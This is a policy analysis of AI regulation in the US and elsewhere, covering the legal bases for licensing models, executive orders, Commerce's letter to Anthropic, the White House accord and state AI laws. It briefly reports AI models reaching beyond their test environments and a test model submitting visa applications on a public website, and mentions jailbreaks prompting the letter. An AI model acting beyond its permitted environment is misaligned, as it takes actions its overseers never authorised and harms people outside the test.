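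The Defense Production Act does not provide for licensing the sale of civilian products, though BIS's use of it to survey AI developers makes it a tempting basis for an AI license. The act lets the president put military orders ahead of others, allocate materials and services for national defense, and demand information from companies. It even forbids the president to use the allocation power to control a material's general distribution in the market, unless the material is scarce, essential to defense, and unobtainable for defense without serious disruption to civilian supply. The allocation power is meant to secure supplies, which is almost the opposite of a license meant to keep a dangerous product off the market. An agency that based a license on the act would probably lose under *Loper Bright* before a court reached the major questions doctrine, which would further weaken its case.

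Export controls have a much stronger legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act expressly provides for licenses, and BIS has long required them for software and technology as well as goods. The AI Diffusion Rule already applied license requirements to the weights of some closed models. *Loper Bright* may also have less force here because it rests on a part of the Administrative Procedure Act that does not apply to export rules, although a judge would probably still interpret the statute independently.

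But the act covers exports, not releases in general. A company that kept the weights in Virginia and sold access to American customers would export nothing. Selling access to foreigners is a harder case, because the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights, and BIS has long said that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. Publishing the weights online would send them abroad, but BIS's regulations generally exempt published software. BIS could try to change that exemption.

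A rule restricting the release of model weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The government could also argue that model weights are unlike source code, because people cannot read billions of numbers to learn what a programmer meant. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

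Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. A practice is unfair to consumers only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC would have to show that releasing an unlicensed model meets this test before anyone knew what the model did. That may be possible for a model with a known dangerous flaw, but not for every model above a computing threshold. To write a rule on unfair practices, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, which could be hard to show if only a few companies can train such models.

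The FTC's power to write rules on unfair competition would not offer an easy way around this. Craig cites two cases from the summer of 2024 in which courts disagreed about whether this power let the agency ban agreements that stop workers from joining competitors. In *ATS Tree Services v. FTC*, a judge in Pennsylvania thought the ban was probably lawful. In *Ryan, LLC v. FTC*, a judge in Texas set it aside 28 days later, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. A court that doubts the FTC can ban these agreements is unlikely to find that it has implied authority to license the AI industry.

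| Statute | Established use | Main obstacle to the license | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for military orders, surveys of industry | No power to license civilian products | Court strikes the rule down |
| Export Control Reform Act | Licenses for goods, software and technology sent abroad | Does not cover domestic releases; possible free-speech limits on published weights | Valid for some transfers of weights abroad, but not for releases in general |
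| FTC Act, Section 5 | Action against unfair or deceptive practices | Requires likely consumer injury; no licensing system | Court strikes the rule down |

These predictions are least certain for exports, where courts have decided few comparable cases. Agencies could combine narrower measures, such as reports under the Defense Production Act, licenses for sending model weights abroad, and FTC action against false safety claims. The government would then learn a good deal about frontier models and could restrict some transfers, but it could not stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model in the United States. Only a new statute could reliably give it that power. Such a statute would remove the major questions objection, but the free-speech questions about published weights would remain.

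### Rules struck down and rules dropped for fear of it

Courts publish their reasons for striking down a rule, but an agency that abandons a draft because its lawyers expect to lose in court rarely says so and may never release the draft. The federal AI record contains no provision struck down by a court. Doubts about legal authority appear in the public record of three failed efforts, though the evidence that these doubts contributed to the failures varies.

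The legal explanation is strongest for the FEC, whose chairman cited a lack of power and which refused the deepfake petition without any change of president. The explanation is weaker for the SEC, because the private-fund ruling threatened only part of the proposal and came after a long delay. The CFPB mentioned doubts about its authority when it withdrew the data-broker proposal, but its new leaders disliked the proposal and had good reason to cite those doubts. *Loper Bright* gives an administration a respectable way to drop a rule it opposes, because officials can say that the best reading of the statute does not support it.

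Agencies' win rates in court cannot measure how much deference matters, because agencies adjust what they attempt. Stiglitz points out that generous deference may encourage agencies to read the law more boldly, which would leave their win rate unchanged even if deference mattered a great deal. The Congressional Research Service (2024) also judged that Chevron likely influenced how agencies regulated.

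Agencies' success rate in court can be misleading because it can rise even as courts become stricter, if agencies abandon rules that are likely to lose. Suppose agencies issue 100 rules, of which 70 are cautious and win 90% of the time, and 30 are bold and win 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 75%. Courts then become stricter, the bold rules' chances fall to 20%, and agencies abandon 20 of the 30. The success rate rises to about 81%, although a fifth of the rules have disappeared.

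If an agency lacks the power to issue a rule, dropping it for fear of a lawsuit saves everyone the cost of litigation. It is more worrying when an agency overestimates the legal risk, or cannot afford years of litigation, and drops a rule that a court would have upheld. The SEC's abandoned protections for ordinary investors may be an example, since they had a reasonably firm basis in the statute.

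Researchers could use the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, to test whether fear of the courts leads agencies to drop plans. If it does, plans that rested on broad or old powers should have disappeared more often after June 2024 than plans that Congress had expressly ordered, and the difference should have appeared before the November election. That window is only about four months, which is short for agencies that often take years to write a rule. The agenda is also incomplete. Internal legal memos would be better evidence, but agencies can usually withhold them as privileged advice.

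## Executive orders, letters and voluntary agreements used instead of rules

An administration that doubts it could finish a rule, or defend one in court, has quicker ways to act on AI. Presidents Biden and Trump have both used executive orders and agreements with companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used a confidential letter, which led Anthropic to shut off two of its most advanced models worldwide. Most of these instruments put no new legal duty on AI developers, but the letter imposed one that lasted 18 days.

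### What survived Executive Order 14110

The executive order Biden signed on October 30, 2023 mostly instructed federal agencies to write guidance, study risks, hire specialists and draft rules. It imposed duties on AI developers mainly where Biden could use an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act, under which he told Commerce to collect reports. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

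The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically cancel what agencies had already produced.

| Product of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Commerce's mandatory survey of AI developers, January 2024 | Already sent out before the revocation |
| Commerce's proposed rule on model reporting | Stalled |
| AI Safety Institute, a testing center within Commerce | Renamed twice, still operating |
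| Budget office's requirements for agencies' own use of AI, March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 by a version that kept some safeguards |
| Voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI, July 2024 | Outlasted the order |
| Pilot program giving researchers access to computing power | Continued after the revocation |

Most of the products that helped the government do its own work survived, but the one that would have put a continuing duty on companies did not. This fits the research finding that presidents are less likely to revoke executive orders whose effects are already complete.

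An agency program can also survive but change greatly. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and no statute protected its mission. In June 2025 the department dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that White House officials recently asked its staff to report to them informally, which raised concerns about its independence. An evaluator that answers to the White House could come under pressure to clear a favored company's model or find fault with a disfavored company's model.

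### The June 2026 order on early testing

Trump's first major step toward checking frontier models before release was Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American success in AI partly to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". It created a voluntary framework for developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the agencies gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

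The framework depends on a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cyber defense agency and the Treasury are to develop. The NSA will use it to decide whether a model counts as frontier AI. Companies in the framework can ask in advance whether a model they are building is likely to qualify. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a company might otherwise underestimate its model and break its commitment by releasing it.

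Keeping the definition secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score below the cutoff, but it also prevents them from checking how their models are classified. They could have checked this under Commerce's abandoned reporting rule, which used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In an ordinary rulemaking, the agency would have had to publish the definition and respond to criticism of it.

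Heise describes the companies as "voluntold". That is partly true, since several AI developers sell to the government and Nvidia needs export licenses for some of its chips. Such companies have good reasons to accept requests they could legally refuse.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce acted against two models without relying on the voluntary framework. In a June 12 letter, it told Anthropic that the company needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad and those in the United States who were not lawful residents. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign.

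The government did not publicly explain its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models, or bypassing their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had the power to tell a company, privately and in writing, that a particular export now needs a license even though no published rule requires one. Exporting without the license is then a violation, with criminal penalties if it is willful. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly sent these "is informed" letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, often as a first step toward a public restriction.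 Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

#### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let outside lawyers examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter was broader than the regulation it cited. The regulation concerns support for military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models.

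The essay's main objection was that a customer who uses a model may not be receiving an export. Under BIS's regulations, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. The rule probably covers a foreign employee at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights. But an ordinary customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

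Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival copy a model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay counters that BIS does not count giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's object code (the version a computer runs) as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

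The analogy is helpful but not conclusive, because copying a model's abilities through distillation may be much cheaper than copying a program through reverse engineering. But that is an argument for changing the regulation, which BIS could have done without prior public comment, as it did with its chip rules. The statute would still have limited how broadly BIS could define "export".

The essay also considered other legal routes:

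- Law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make controlled items. But the letter required a license for the models, not for particular answers.
- Treasury can restrict services under the 1977 emergency powers act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from that act. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23 and argued that Fable and its answers are such materials.
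- BIS could have used a published control on the models themselves. The essay says this was unavailable because Commerce had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

The last point needs correcting. Commerce had only announced that it was rescinding the rule, whose control on model weights was still on the books when Commerce sent the letter. Using that control would have meant enforcing a rule that officials had publicly condemned, and it covered transfers of weights, not customers' access.

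#### Why the letter ended

Commerce withdrew the letter on June 30, a week after Legion Legaltech filed its lawsuit. The reason is uncertain. Anthropic may have satisfied officials that it had dealt with the jailbreaks. Commerce's lawyers may have wanted to avoid defending a novel theory in court. The department may also have expected Anthropic to cut off only foreign users, and changed its mind when American customers lost the models too. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the dates alone don't show which. If Anthropic made no changes to address the jailbreaks, the legal or commercial explanations would be more likely.

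The withdrawal left the legal question open, since courts rarely rule on an order that no longer exists, so Commerce could try the same approach again. Commerce usually follows private letters with a public restriction of the same kind, but in November BIS instead addressed remote access by restricting the chips in foreign data centers, which was much safer legally.

Just Security also raised concerns about unequal treatment. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company. A published rule covering every model with the same weakness would have made that suspicion easier to test. Just Security concluded that unless the government would consider broader safety regulation, Commerce might be left with only one-off private letters. If so, a lack of ordinary rules may make sudden interventions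 like this one more likely.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

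The same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the existing legal definition of AI still applies for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress. A new definition could eventually affect which systems a law covers, but the order itself changed only the government's vocabulary.

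In the accord, each company accepted responsibility for the safety of its own technology and agreed to four layers of checks. The company should monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the results and make sure any problems are fixed.

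*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

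Companies had made similar promises in 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments that included internal and external security testing before release. Every signatory of the new accord except xAI had joined those commitments, as had Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign in 2026. The earlier promises did not prevent the incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments. Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the promises, so they may still have had some effect.

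#### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

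The dates are useful because anyone can check whether a company has met them. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the timetable, companies would also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure the controls against.

The published commitments do not specify important details, such as what access an auditor gets and whether the public sees the findings. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it. Auditors of public companies' accounts face the same conflict of interest, but federal law sets rules for their independence and a federal oversight board inspects their work. The accord provides no equivalent rules or oversight for AI safety auditors.

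### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists the three vice chairs as Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. Under its charter, the task force must plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" and recommend how agencies can respond better with the powers they already have.

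The Force's first action went further than the accord. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the Force was requiring AI companies to report such incidents and fix the cause. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

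The Force described reporting AI incidents as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies unless a statute authorizes it, so a company that ignores the Force may anger officials but does not break the law by doing so.

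The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, although its leaders had warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Michael is to build the system that companies will use to report incidents.

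Commerce's stalled reporting rule would have required some of this under a statute with penalties. The Force is also asking for prompt incident reports, which the rule would not have required.

### What is legally binding

Companies can leave the June testing framework or abandon the accord without breaking any law. The Force's reporting demand is worded more strongly but has no known legal basis of its own. Existing laws still give the pledges some indirect legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was, the FTC could sue it for deception, and shareholders could sue if the false statement misled them. A company that openly drops a pledge faces much less legal risk than one that lies about keeping it.

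The Justice Department added another indirect pressure on December 3, the day the accord's deadlines came out, with new guidance for federal prosecutors. They will use it to assess the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges, so a company already at risk of prosecution has a reason to follow the guidance even though it creates no new offense.

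### Removing state rules by the same means

The Trump administration has also used orders and agency statements to try to remove state regulation. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 11, 2025), presents this as the next step after revoking Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of state AI laws it considered onerous. He also asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would preempt, or override, state AI laws.

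An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Preemption comes from the Constitution, federal statutes, and rules that agencies make under those statutes. The order therefore directed two regulators to look for existing powers they might use to preempt state laws.

#### The communications regulator

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already begun asking in 2025 whether state AI laws obstructed its work. Trump's order directed the FCC's chairman, once Commerce had published its list, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Twenty-three state attorneys general replied to the commission's inquiry in opposition.

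The states have a strong legal case. The Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state laws that prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services, but an AI model is not such a service. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to act. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), after the FCC repealed federal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic and tried to stop states from writing their own. The court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket preemption because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to impose it.

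The major questions doctrine adds to the difficulty. Displacing state AI laws nationwide would be a decision of great political significance, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Supreme Court has treated such refusals by Congress as a sign that an agency lacks the power it claims.

To preempt state AI laws with a federal disclosure standard, the commission would also have to write a new regulation through a full rulemaking. It does not appear to have adopted any rule preempting those laws by December 2026.

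#### The Federal Trade Commission

Trump gave the FTC 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deception applies to AI, including when it preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a law against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's, might force a developer to make an accurate model give inaccurate answers and so deceive its users. The FTC released a proposed statement in July 2026, more than three months late, and does not appear to have issued a final one.

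Even a final statement would have little legal force against the states, because only Congress or an agency acting with the force of law can preempt state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer when the Food and Drug Administration declared, in the preamble to a rule, that federal law preempted certain lawsuits. One reason was that the agency had given states no chance to comment on that position. The FTC may avoid that criticism by publishing a proposal first.

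The theory also has a serious weakness. When federal and state requirements conflict, courts often ask whether a company could comply with both. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state and told users it had done so would probably not be deceiving them. The theory works better against a state law that required a developer to alter answers and forbade it to disclose the change.

#### The same obstacles

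These efforts are a useful comparison because industry opposition and a change of president, two of the usual explanations for failure, do not readily apply. Many AI companies would welcome fewer state laws, and the same president has been in office throughout. The agencies have still moved slowly and taken no binding action. This supports the view that weak legal authority holds agencies back whether they want more regulation or less, although other priorities or ordinary slowness could also explain the delay.

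Officials who favor deregulation can discourage states from passing AI laws just by threatening lawsuits or preemption, even if they would lose in court. This gives them an advantage over regulators who want companies to spend money on safety, since they usually need the companies to believe that the requirement will last.

### Speed against certainty

The table lists where each of the main instruments stood in early December 2026.

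| Instrument | Date | Binding on AI companies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | Only where it used an existing statute | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 11, 2025 | No, directs agencies | In force |
| Early-testing order, 14409 | June 2, 2026 | No | In force, participation voluntary |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | Yes | Withdrawn June 30, 2026 |
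| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | No | Apparently still a proposal |
| Industry accord | September 29, 2026 | No | First deadlines December 31, 2026 |
| Incident reporting to the Force | October 9, 2026 | Officials say so, but name no penalty | Reporting system under construction |
| Justice Department guidance | December 3, 2026 | No, but can affect prosecutions | In use |

The clearest benefit of orders, letters and voluntary agreements is speed. Companies are due to hire auditors 93 days after signing the accord, while Commerce took more than three times as long after Biden's order just to propose its reporting rule. Even a fast rulemaking would probably be too slow to address a newly discovered flaw in a dangerous model. Mistakes can also end sooner, as the letter to Anthropic did.

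Commerce's letter gave Anthropic and its customers little due process, with no public chance to respond before it took effect. A few days of consultation might have revealed that Anthropic would have to cut off American users too. Commerce could have published its reasons, set an expiry date and promised a quick hearing while still acting almost as fast. Congress could require all three in a new statute.

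Voluntary agreements pose almost no threat to due process, because companies can refuse them. But the companies most likely to cut corners can also refuse, or can sign and do very little. They work best when a company already wants to do roughly what it promises and worries mainly that its rivals will not. A shared timetable may ease that worry if each company can see whether the others are keeping to it.

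A rule might not have succeeded if it had been tried instead, and a voluntary audit that takes place does more for safety than a mandatory one in an abandoned proposal. However, the model-card rule for health software kept binding developers under a hostile administration, which none of the instruments in the table has yet done.

The record of private letters is also incomplete. The public knows about this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the text. A company that received a narrower letter could comply without disclosing it, so nobody outside the government can say how often Commerce has used this power on AI models or how long such restrictions usually last.

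## AI laws cut back or dropped in US states and other countries

Unlike US federal agencies, state and foreign legislatures do not need authority from an old statute to regulate AI, and a new US president cannot freeze their bills. Many of their AI laws have still failed or been cut back, usually while the same party stayed in power, so the causes cannot all be specific to federal rulemaking.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

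Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to AI used in decisions on jobs, housing, health care, insurance and similar matters. Developers of these systems and larger businesses using them would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, assess risks regularly and publish detailed disclosures, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

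Colorado's leaders began to back away from the state's AI bill as soon as it was signed. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it "with reservations" and urged industry to help "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week later, trade groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had not addressed most of their concerns. Polis, the bill's sponsor Robert Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser then promised in a letter to revise the law, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). This gave companies good reason to keep lobbying instead of preparing for the law's original requirements.

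Colorado Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025, which drew four rival bills on the state's AI law and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed the next day, mainly over how liable companies should be when their AI discriminates (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Legislators instead delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

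Polis said he was concerned about the law's cost to government and businesses, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* notes that his highest estimate for the state was $6 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $750 million budget gap the session was mainly meant to close, so the state's costs are a weak explanation for the delay. The costs to businesses could have been far higher.

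#### The 2026 replacement

In March 2026 a working group that Polis had appointed released a draft replacement. Legislators introduced a nearly identical bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1 and passed it 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on May 14. Davis Polk (2026) lists the main duties that the new law dropped, and *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) contains the new ones.

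| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | Removed |
| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Required | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | Detailed disclosures | A notice that the technology is in use |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Plain description within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
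| Start date | February 1, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The new law also exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, which avoids the drafting problem that critics found in the SEC's proposal. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

xAI had sued to block the 2024 law in April 2026. The federal government moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that making companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser that suspended enforcement, as McDermott's *Colorado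 AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) explains. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

Most of the cuts were already in the draft that the working group published the month before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain them, though it may have hurried legislators into passing the bill. Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, and said the bill also reflected the Trump administration's decision to regulate AI differently. Trump's order against state AI laws came in December 2025, early enough to have influenced the draft.

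Groups on both sides accepted the compromise. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association testified for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce were among those who asked for amendments. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic legislator, told colleagues that the bill did far too little but was better than nothing.

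The lobbying has continued. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The office of Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that the statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. This is a real concern because Colorado gets a new attorney general in January.

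A court could also still block the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction against whichever version is then law. The privacy group EPIC thinks the changes may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

### California's two frontier-AI bills

California provides the closest comparison between a bill that failed and one that succeeded. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, Senate Bill 53, on September 29, 2025.

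SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

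| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Removed |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | Ban removed |
| Independent audits | Every year | Removed |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Included | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
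| New state oversight board | Included | Removed |

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

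Those reasons fit poorly with *California SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed a year later. It also relies on a computing threshold, 10^26 training operations, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It even includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Newsom's objection to the threshold was therefore not decisive by itself. He could reply that a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light, but that would mean the weight of the duties was the real obstacle.

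Other explanations may also be true. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI after the veto, and SB 53 drew directly on it. The report gave him evidence he had said was missing. Transformer also quotes an advocate, Jim Steyer, who thought Newsom's need for money from the technology industry would weigh on his decision. The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate sponsored SB 1047, says he vetoed that bill under pressure. Neither the courts nor a change of government played any part.

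Early concessions did not always prevent a veto. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and softened some of the legal remedies, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. The next year legislators made much larger concessions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they responded to opponents' concerns by removing audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and taking away the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

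### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025. As passed, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She said she wanted a common standard with California. San Francisco Public Press had reported intense lobbying in both states and late amendments that removed some of the sponsors' strongest provisions.

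The final act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and keep the state informed about who owns them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). New York's financial regulator can also write rules under the act.

Illinois's 2026 Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, resembles New York's law but also requires independent audits of large developers, one of the duties that California had dropped twice. It is the main exception to the pattern of each new state bill requiring less.

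The audits may be weaker than they look. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for AI safety, and the act gives no agency explicit power to define them. As under the White House accord, companies will choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, with only the risk of a later lawsuit to discourage companies from hiring a lenient one.

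### Europe's withdrawn directive and delayed duties

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of the European Parliament and the member states agreeing on it. It formally withdrew it that October.

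Industry groups had argued that the proposed directive duplicated the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. The two overlap only partly. The product directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products, while the withdrawn proposal would also have covered fault-based claims, including some against companies that use AI. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation to help European companies compete. The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. Vice President Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris the same week, but the Commission must have drafted its plans before he spoke.

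#### The high-risk duties

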